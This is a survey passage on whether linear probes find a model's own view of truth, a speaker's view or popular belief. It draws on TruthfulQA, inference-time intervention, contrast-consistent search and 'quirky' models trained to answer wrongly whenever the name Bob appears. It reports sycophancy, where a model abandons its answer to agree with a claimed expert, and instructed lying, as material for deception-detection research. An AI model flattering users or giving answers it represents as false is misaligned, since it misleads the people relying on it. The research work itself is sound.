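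More recent models seem to need less of this repair. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on negated ones, in eight Llama models of increasing ability. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, succeeded on four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, and succeeded on all six in the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Still, four types of probe gave nearly the same results in the more capable models, which suggests that the failures of 2023 came largely from the models and less from the design of the probes.

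Bao and colleagues also checked whether a probe could produce a truth direction by itself. They replaced all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model with random numbers and fitted the same probes to statements about animals. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The information the probes use therefore comes from training on text.

### Do different tasks share a direction?

In 2025, researchers reported that truth classifiers fitted on different question-answering tasks point in nearly unrelated directions and don't work on one another's tasks. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues found much the same in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). For each task, they averaged the difference between the hidden state of the correct answer and those of the wrong ones over fifty questions. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity,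 which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the directions from school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most similarities were within 0.17 of zero and the highest was 0.31.

The accuracies partly support this. In the three smallest models, the direction from the science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45. The science direction lowered accuracy on a task of picking the most natural ending for a passage, but raised it on biology and world history by 5 to 22 points in all three models, so directions with low similarity can still have much in common.

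Part of the problem is that cosine similarity is a misleading measure in spaces this large. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so a value of 0.1 is already well above chance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point to another difficulty. Hidden states vary a lot along relatively few directions and hardly at all along the thousands of others. Two probes can have very different weights on the dimensions that barely vary and still sort every statement the same way. They propose weighting the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

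similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

This formula predicts how well a probe from one dataset does on another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. Still, the result shows that low cosines are weak evidence for separate notions of truth. Probes for statements that are true by definition have a cosine near zero with probes for ordinary facts, yet they rank ordinary facts with an AUROC of 0.99.

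### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues used their own datasets to test how far a truth direction extends, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They had another model write about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds and removed the poor ones by hand:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as an inference from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C"
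- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"

For ethical truth, the statements were 4,000 short descriptions of actions adapted from an existing dataset, each followed by the verdict that the action is or isn't wrong. Probes fitted on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. The ethical result is a little hard to reconcile with the view that the direction tracks the physical world, because the labels record what people generally regard as right or wrong. A direction that tracks whether people would agree with a statement would cover moral verdicts without further assumptions.

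The same probes failed on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One set contains sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers. They then repeated each question, adding a short biography of an expert and the answer that the expert believed was right. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5 per cent of cases. The researchers paired each switch with a case in which the expert had named the model's original answer, so that agreeing was honest.

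In both halves of each pair, the model's answer matches what the supposed expert has just said. A direction that tracked the view of the most authoritative person in the conversation would score the two alike, which is roughly what happened. Another possible reason is that an answer that mostly names a letter may carry little of what the probe learned from full sentences. The model does represent the difference, because probes fitted on the sycophantic answers detect them almost perfectly. Chat training seems to have made the difference harder to detect with an ordinary truth probe. In the versions of the models trained only to predict text, probes fitted on the other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with about 0.6 in the chat versions.

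For the other set, Ying and colleagues took ordinary true and false statements and put an instruction in front of them to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies, because the user now expects falsehoods. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, because it would rank the true statements above the false ones. A probe for doing what the user expects should score close to 1. The result, near 0.55, fits neither, and suggests that the instruction changes the hidden states so much that the direction barely separates true statements from false ones. Some trace of literal truth survives. A probe fitted on this set, and so trained to score false statements higher, got an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, which means it tended to score false statements higher there too.

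A probe fitted on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes fitted on a single dataset don't find it. They describe a spectrum from directions that work everywhere to directions that work for only one kind of statement. But the probe that works everywhere can't be detecting truth about the world, because it has to score true statements higher in ordinary conversation and false statements higher after the instruction to be dishonest. It might track whether a statement is honest by the standards of the conversation. It might also just add up several narrower directions, since 8,192 weights are more than enough to do that.

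An intervention points towards the second possibility. Ying and colleagues shifted the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model along each direction and, for 1,024 factual questions, measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one dataset raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Both effects are small, and factual questions naturally favour directions that come from factual datasets. The contrast with the strong effects that Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 may also be partly due to the task. They asked the model to judge whether a statement was true, and a model could use a truth direction for that without using it to recall a name or a date.

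### Facts inside fiction

Probes trained without any fiction still gave higher scores to "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Peter Pan can fly" than to versions that are false in the stories, even though both statements are false in the real world. Ying and colleagues made the false versions by negating the sentence, changing a number or swapping in a wrong name, so familiar pairs of names are unlikely to explain the whole result.

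One can read the transfer as evidence that the direction tracks what texts establish. Frodo carries the Ring in the books, thousands of reviews and summaries repeat this, and nothing outside those texts makes it true. If the same direction marks statements about Frodo's journey and about the boiling point of water as true, perhaps it does so because both appear consistently in the corpus.

But people who say that Peter Pan can fly usually mean that he can fly in the story, which is a true statement about a real play and book. A model that tracked the truth would therefore mark the sentence as true. Ying and colleagues also placed each statement after a request to "tell me a fact", and someone who answers that request with a sentence about Peter Pan is clearly talking about the story. On this reading, the transfer shows only that the model treats the sentence as a statement about the story,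 and the direction could still depend on what rock and the ocean floor are actually like when the subject is geology.

The fictional statements can't settle the question, because a story's text is what makes statements about the story true. The corpus can't be wrong about where Frodo went unless it is missing part of the story or includes a careless summary. Changing the context would at least test whether the model supplies unstated words such as "in the story". "Sherlock Holmes was a detective in Victorian London" is true of Conan Doyle's stories and false in a list of real police records, so a direction that follows the intended meaning should score it differently in the two contexts. A probe could also be tested against popular belief. Many people think that Holmes says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in the original stories, but that exact phrase never occurs in them. A probe that scored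 this claim as false might still be following Conan Doyle's text or the scholars who have pointed out the mistake.

The model represents truth in fiction and empirical truth partly separately. Ying and colleagues used a method that removes from the hidden states everything a linear probe could use to tell true from false for one kind of statement. After they did this for any one of the five kinds, new probes could still separate true from false perfectly for each of the others. So the hidden states contain information about empirical facts that is useless for judging fiction, and a researcher could try to use it to build a probe for the physical world. She would still have to find out whether that information tracks the world or human beliefs about it, because Ying and colleagues asked for empirical statements that were basic, uncontroversial and widely known.

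## Tests where public belief and the record differ

Misconceptions, such as the belief that Napoleon was unusually short, can show whether a probe's output matches what experts believe or what the public believes. Much of the research on misconceptions uses one set of questions, TruthfulQA.

### Questions that invite a wrong answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and another is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Each question comes with several true and false reference answers and a source. An answer counts as true as long as it says nothing literally false about the real world. Because this includes answers like "No comment", Lin and colleagues also scored whether each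 answer was informative.

The researchers tested some of the questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarded those it consistently got right. They kept 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them.

The best result came from the same GPT-3 model with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. The human score of 94 per cent comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so it measures how well a careful reader can look up the answers rather than what the public believes.

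Larger models were generally less truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of openly available models, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute the trend to imitation. Larger models are better at predicting what people write, and people often write about the seven years of bad luck.

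The selection of questions could also explain part of the trend, since removing questions that the largest GPT-3 got right lowers its score. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to filter the questions, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not the main problem. Paraphrasing the original questions also made little difference. Small models benefited from giving less informative answers, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help.

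This is good evidence that the 2021 models' outputs repeated common errors in their corpora, as expected from the training loss. It doesn't show whether their hidden states also contained the corrections.

### Weaknesses of the test

The 2021 scores are a poor guide to current models. Developers now also train chat models on people's judgements of their answers, so a good score no longer shows what text prediction alone would produce. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have learned them from its training data. A high score for the model or for a probe could then reflect memory of the test.

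Some of the reference answers are doubtful. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 per cent of those they saw, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the checkers were sometimes mistaken. *HalluLens* (2025), a later set of tests for fabricated answers, notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. For example, one question asks in which countries people work longer hours than in Mexico, and the answer can change from year to year. Simple rules that exploit patterns in the answer options can also do well on the original multiple-choice version. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses an updated version with 790 questions and two options each.

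A more serious problem for separating popular belief from expert consensus is that Lin and colleagues didn't measure how many people believe each false answer. They only required that some people would give it. For example, GPT-3 falsely answered that the US government caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most people reject that claim, so a probe that marks it false could be tracking either public belief or expert consensus. TruthfulQA therefore has fewer than 817 questions that can distinguish the two.

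### Probing and steering attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA to look for information that a model has but doesn't use in its answers. They studied LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's hidden state. They paired every question with each of its reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. They fitted a separate linear probe to each head. Many did no better than guessing, but the best probe, on a head in the 14th layer, labelled 83.3 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly.

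When LLaMA-7B wrote its own answers, only about 32 per cent of them were true. Li and colleagues describe a gap of 40 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's output. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which only has to judge existing answers. Each question has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers, so a probe that called every answer false would be right about 56 per cent of the time.

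To test whether the model could use this information, they changed the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes while it wrote:

new output = old output + α σ θ

Here θ is the mass-mean direction for the head, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the change. They applied it at every token to 48 heads. They also tried it on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA with further training in following instructions. Each model's answers were scored on questions that had played no part in finding the directions:

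| Model | True answers, before and after | Truth score × informativeness score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

Steering in a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's combined score by less than one point, so the choice of direction matters. Part of the gain in truthfulness came from less informative answers. Vicuna's informativeness fell from about 93 to 84 per cent, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truth score. With stronger steering, LLaMA-7B more often answered "I have no comment".

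The directions also helped slightly on ordinary questions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on questions people had typed into Google, where the alternative to the correct answer was a plausible false one written by GPT-4. It rose from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent on an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

These results show that a model can repeat a myth while its hidden states distinguish the myth from the correction, so LLaMA-7B had learned more than the popular view. But the correct answers in TruthfulQA come from reference works that are also in the training corpus. Wikipedia is the cited source for about 60 per cent of the questions. A model that had learned what encyclopaedias and debunkers write about knuckle cracking would give the same result as one that had inferred what cracking does to knuckles.

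Steering doesn't resolve this either, because it may get the model to imitate a careful writer instead of a typical one. In a comparison that used 5 per cent of the questions, steering raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers to 49.1 per cent, and putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5. The examples presumably lead the model to continue with the same kind of answer, and steering may do much the same.

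The probes may also have learned features peculiar to TruthfulQA. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, fitted a probe to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using only TruthfulQA. It was right 82.3 per cent of the time on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54.4 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave about 63 per cent on both. The probe may have relied on style, since correct answers in TruthfulQA often deny something or decline to answer, while the myths tend to be confident assertions. Probes fitted on more than 40 datasets reached about 70 per cent on new kinds of task, so the model does have a more general truth direction that fitting on TruthfulQA alone doesn't find.

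### Training on ordinary facts and testing on myths

Li and colleagues trained their probes on labels that already matched the experts' views. A more informative test would fit a probe on questions where the public and the experts agree, then check which group it matches on misconceptions. *Representation Engineering* (2023) comes close to this design. Its method extracts hidden states from a model as it evaluates whether an answer is correct, takes differences between pairs of these states, and uses the direction along which the differences vary most. One version computed the direction from 50 school science questions, without their labels, and used another 25 questions to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true".

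The method then chose an answer to each TruthfulQA question, where only one of several options is correct. For comparison, the researchers took the answer whose words the model found most probable, and separately asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words. The percentages of correct choices for three Llama 2 chat models were:

| Parameters | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Direction from science questions |
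|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 |

In the largest model, the direction from science questions picked the correct answer about twice as often as likelihood did. This is evidence that the direction tracks neither likely wording nor popular belief, since a direction that tracked popular belief should have favoured the myths. The evidence is limited because many of the myths are not majority beliefs. The direction was also wrong on about a third of the questions, and we don't know whether those errors are concentrated on the myths that most people believe, as they would be if it partly tracked popular belief.

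The table also shows that larger models don't always do worse on misconceptions. Results based on likelihood don't improve with size, but those based on the model's own ratings improve a lot. The 70-billion-parameter model often assigns a higher probability to a myth than to its correction, yet still rates the correction as more truthful.

*Representation Engineering* concludes too quickly that low scores on the standard test largely reflect dishonesty, in the sense that the model knowingly gives answers that depart from its internal concept of truth. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with outputs in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions. The probes were more accurate on all three, but most disagreements arose where the probe or the output was uncertain. The probe was often confidently right while the output was confidently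 wrong on only one set, where the probe also made many errors. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given none. After further training on correct answers, GPT-2 XL's outputs were more accurate than the probes on two of the three sets. None of the sets focuses on misconceptions, so a model might still be confidently inconsistent about myths, but a probe's higher accuracy is not enough to show this.

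*How well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a broader test of about 1,500 probes for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The probes were fitted with eight methods on 18 datasets, some containing simple facts and others containing tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Of the probes that worked well across datasets, 94.6 per cent appeared to measure more than likelihood, judging by their results on TruthfulQA. Many of them were still less accurate than asking the model for a careful rating. In the comments, the post's author doubts that TruthfulQA can separate truth from what people think.

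Sturgeon and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about past beliefs. They fitted a probe to Marks and Tegmark's simple statements and applied it to the statements they had written for their historical characters. Truths that the characters would have accepted averaged +0.41. Falsehoods that they would have accepted, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, averaged −1.10, and falsehoods that they would have rejected averaged −0.97. Past acceptance therefore did not raise the scores of false statements. Truths that the characters would have rejected, such as germ theory, scored slightly lower than truths they would have accepted, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

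The model does carry information about what people used to believe. A second probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. So the first probe could in principle have relied on past belief but did not. This doesn't test current popular belief, though, because few people today believe in the aether and a modern corpus mostly mentions it as a mistake.

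A more direct test would start from surveys. A researcher would collect claims for which pollsters have measured the share of people who agree, including false claims that most people believe and true ones that most people reject. She would fit a probe to plain facts, such as the locations of cities, apply it to the survey claims, and estimate

score = a + b E + c P + d L,

where E is 1 if specialists accept the claim and 0 if they don't, P is the share of the public that accepts it, and L is the log probability of its wording. A probe that follows the public would have a large c and a b near zero. The true but unpopular claims are essential, because otherwise a probe that marked every surprising sentence false would seem to side with the experts. It would also help to record how often the corpus corrects each myth. If the probe gets only the often-corrected myths right, it probably relies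 on the corrections. Even this test couldn't separate the experts from the world, because its labels would come from the experts.

### Shares and frequencies

Numbers allow a finer comparison than true or false, because a model's estimate can lie anywhere between the public's and the official one. Let o be the official figure, p the public's average estimate and m the model's. Then

λ = (m − o) / (p − o)

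is 0 if the model matches the official figure and 1 if it matches the public. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in an occupation are women, the public guesses 25 per cent, and a model gives 30. Then λ is about 0.67, and the model is closer to the public. The formula is useful only where p and o are well apart. If they differ by two points, an error of one point in the model's figure changes λ by a half.

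Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender Bias and Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave chat models sentences with two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked who was late. The models' choices matched people's perceptions of which jobs men and women do better than they matched official employment statistics, and were more skewed by gender than either.

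That result suggests that popular belief strongly influences what models write, but it is weak evidence about what they encode. A model might correctly estimate that 70 per cent of the people in an occupation are women. If it always picks the more likely reading, it will choose "she" every time, so its answers will look more biased than its estimate. The averaging calculation turns a share of writers into a majority vote in the same way. Asking the model for a percentage would avoid the problem, as would reading a number from its hidden states, which researchers have done for geography and economic statistics.

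Causes of death would make a good test because people's errors about them follow a pattern. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how often various causes kill people. Respondents tended to overestimate rare, dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate common ones such as diabetes. A model that followed popular belief should make the same errors, but so should one that tracked how often texts mention each cause, because newspapers give more space to a tornado than to a death from diabetes. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by counting mentions in the corpus and looking for causes that the press covers heavily but the public doesn't overestimate. She would also need new public estimates, because both death rates and beliefs about them may have changed since 1978. A model that matched the official death rates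 might simply have learned them from published tables.

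## Whether a probe reads the model's view or a speaker's

A probe whose output matches expert opinion where experts and the public disagree could still be tracking what a particular speaker would say. Researchers have tested for this by putting speakers with known opinions into the input, and by training models to answer wrongly for one named speaker. Much of this work began with a dispute over contrast-consistent search, the method that looks for a truth direction without labels.

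### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to avoid human labels because people make mistakes and may be unable to judge the answers of more capable models. They take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The hidden states at the end of the two texts differ in two obvious ways: the last word is different, and only one of the answers is right. To remove the effect of the last word, they subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe p that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

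loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the loss also has a confidence term, on the right, which is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". Its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 to both. The first probe's answer to the question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.85, which counts as a yes.

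The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "yes". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so they used a little information from the labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. The models themselves answered 67.2 per cent correctly, after an adjustment that made them give each of the two answers equally often. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Most of the questions were about a given text, such as whether a film review was positive, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the method works on facts the models learned in training.

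Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. UnifiedQA may have been imitating an unreliable speaker while the probe read something else, or the extra text may simply have confused the model. Burns and colleagues note, in support of the second explanation, that the models behaved much the same when the earlier questions had correct answers.

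### Why any yes-or-no property fits

Levinstein and Herrmann had pointed out particular properties other than truth that satisfy this loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions does. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Then define a probe by

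p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

Putting these values into the two terms gives

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

where the second line holds because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer to each question is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, which is the rule itself. By this measure, a probe that counts letters is as good as one that is right about everything.

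A second proof shows that a fitted probe's answers can be reversed on any set of questions without changing its loss. Both probabilities for each of those questions are replaced with one minus their value. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the probe's answer from yes to no. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from one, so the consistency term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same if it rewards probabilities near one as much as those near zero. Farquhar and colleagues use this symmetrical version because the original term favours low probabilities for no good reason.

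Both proofs are about which probes could exist, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show which property a real search would find. A linear probe can use only what the hidden states contain, and a model probably doesn't keep a count of letters there. A search is much more likely to find a speaker's opinion, because a model needs that information to predict text well.

### Finding Alice's opinion

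Farquhar and colleagues tested what the search finds by adding distractions to the prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and two versions of a smaller model called T5. In one experiment with pairs of texts about film reviews, they added the word "Banana" to both texts in half of the pairs and "Shed" to both in the rest. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50 per cent in Chinchilla, no better than guessing, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the difficulty is general, because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

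The next experiment added a speaker, Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt included a review and a statement, chosen at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative, followed by a question about the model's own opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues report that probes fitted with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the hidden states still contained information about the review, but the search had found Alice's opinion because it was more prominent.

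Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation in a footnote. The probe may only detect whether the last word of the text, "positive" or "negative", repeats the word Alice used. That wouldn't require the model to represent anyone's opinion.

The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short passage. A few worked examples showed Alice answering correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

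That is better evidence that a search can find a speaker's view, but the effect did not appear with every method or model. On the passages about companies, two simpler methods that use no labels stayed accurate, as did all the methods on the version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the opinion had to be repeated about five times before probes on that version reliably followed it.

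Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural prompt on TruthfulQA. The prompt described a Professor Smith who had been told to read each question literally and avoid common myths. Probes for Chinchilla were more accurate with this prompt than with a plain one. The same instructions without the professor also helped, so the named persona may not matter much. Results for the two T5 models were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. In some cases it should, because a question about what happens when you smash a mirror could be about the superstition unless the instructions are to read it literally. But the result also fits the persona hypothesis, on which a model represents truth as what a reliable kind of writer would say.

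Consistency may have contributed little to the original results. Burns and colleagues also tested a method that takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and uses the direction along which these differences vary most. This method ignores the requirement that probabilities add up to one, yet its accuracy was 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 for the full method. Other methods that use no labels may do better. A later algorithm, from *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, does about as well on TruthfulQA as training on human labels. However, matching human labels can't show whether a method has found the model's view or the labellers' view.

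### Could there be only a few candidates?

Burns had already suggested a way around the problem in 2022. A model might represent only a few properties that behave like truth, such as what a person would say and the model's own view. A researcher could then find all of them and work out which one is the model's view, for example by asking questions that no person can answer but a much more capable model can. The property that represents the human view should give probabilities near one half on these questions, while the one that represents the model's view should give probabilities near zero or one.

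Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model would represent only a few points of view, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions would help it predict internet text. Sturgeon and colleagues found a separate direction for past beliefs, which gives this argument some support.

The number of candidates may not matter much, though. If each question with a known answer rules out half of those that remain, ten questions are enough to choose among 1,024. The difficulty is finding questions on which the candidates differ and the answer is known. Such questions are easy to find for Alice, because anyone can read the film review, but very hard to find for expert consensus and the world.

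Burns's test also depends on people being unsure about what they don't know. Most geologists in 1925 were confident that the continents didn't move, so a direction for their view would have given a confident "false" to the claim that they do. If a researcher at the time had found a second direction that gave a confident "true", it might have been the model's own conclusion or Wegener's view, which was in the corpus because he had published it. Neither the direction's confidence nor the later discovery that the continents do move would have shown which it was.

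### How earlier text changes a probe's verdict

If a truth direction represented the model's settled view of the world, irrelevant text before a statement shouldn't change the probe's output. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested this in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. Before the answer, the prompt labels the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" correct or incorrect. Labeling it incorrect should lower the probe's score for "December" if the probe tracks what the prompt states, but not if it tracks the model's own view of geography.

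The probes generally responded to the preceding sentences, but their output often also changed with text that should have made no difference, namely unrelated sentences and premises whose words had been replaced with random characters. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the dataset, so neither description fits all the probes. The researchers also shifted the hidden state of a premise along the direction and checked whether the score of the conclusion changed appropriately. The results suggest that the models use the direction when they reason from a text.

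Context can also lead a model's hidden states to encode two views at once. In a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, summarised in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, models read short stories in which the main character might have a false belief. Linear probes could accurately read whether the character would think a claim was true and whether someone who knew everything in the story would. Steering along the directions the probes found also improved the models' answers to questions about what characters believe. So a model can keep a character's mistake separate from the facts, at least when the story provides the facts, which no story does if every writer has made the same mistake.

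Models don't always keep their own view separate from a speaker's when they answer questions. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models, all since replaced, questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is always yes, and the models gave it 92.1 per cent of the time when p was true but 54.4 per cent when p was false. They did better on false beliefs, at 80.7 per cent, when the believer was a third person such as James or Mary. When a user said he believed cracking his knuckles would give him arthritis, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether he believed it. The model's view of knuckle cracking seems to have interfered with its answer to a simple question about the user. The cause could be that chat models are trained to correct people, rather than how they represent beliefs.

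A prompt may also change the model's own view. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model that contradicts what it said in another context may not be lying, because the new context may have changed what it believes. This complicates experiments in which researchers tell a model to pretend to be dishonest, as Ying and colleagues did. If the probe's output changes, it may be following the speaker's view or correctly following a change in the model's.

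Conversations raise the same problem. *Not One Belief* trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept the probe fixed while a user asked again, agreed, objected or supplied another answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, 81 wrong answers, to 80 different questions, stayed wrong when the user asked again. The probe's score rose on 79 of those questions, although the request contained no new evidence. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer and fell when the user talked it out of a correct answer. We would expect a truth probe to show these last two changes, but not a higher score when an answer stays wrong.

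*Not One Belief* concludes that the probe's score goes with how firmly the model keeps its answer. A different measure, the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked about its own answer, barely changed when the user asked again, but fell by about 0.85 on average when a user replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. At least one of the two, the probe's score or this probability, is therefore not measuring the model's belief. The finding about the probe may be specific to a few models, because it held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but failed on four others. The paper also cites Sarkar and colleagues, who had two models collaborate in a dialogue and found that one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true.

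### Training in an unreliable speaker

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained models to answer differently depending on the speaker named in the prompt. They finetuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt includes the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it includes the name Bob. In the arithmetic dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78. In another dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob decides by checking the second for words such as "not" or "nobody".

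Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only on prompts with Alice's name. In those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name, where the two differ. To measure the result, they calculated

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC, scored against the correct labels, of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. If the floor were 0.40 and the ceiling 0.90, a probe with an AUROC of 0.845 would recover 89 per cent of the gap.

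The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89 per cent on average. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75 per cent. Methods that don't use labels, including contrast-consistent search, also transferred well from Alice to Bob. Even probes trained to predict Bob's answers from his own prompts didn't simply follow the model's output when the name changed to Alice.

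These results came from middle layers, and probes on later layers were less predictable. Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern in UnifiedQA. Their probe stayed accurate on the misleading questions when it used the part of the model that processes the prompt, but its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent when it used the part that generates the answer. The probe in *Not One Belief* used the last layer, which may be one reason it followed the answer the model kept.

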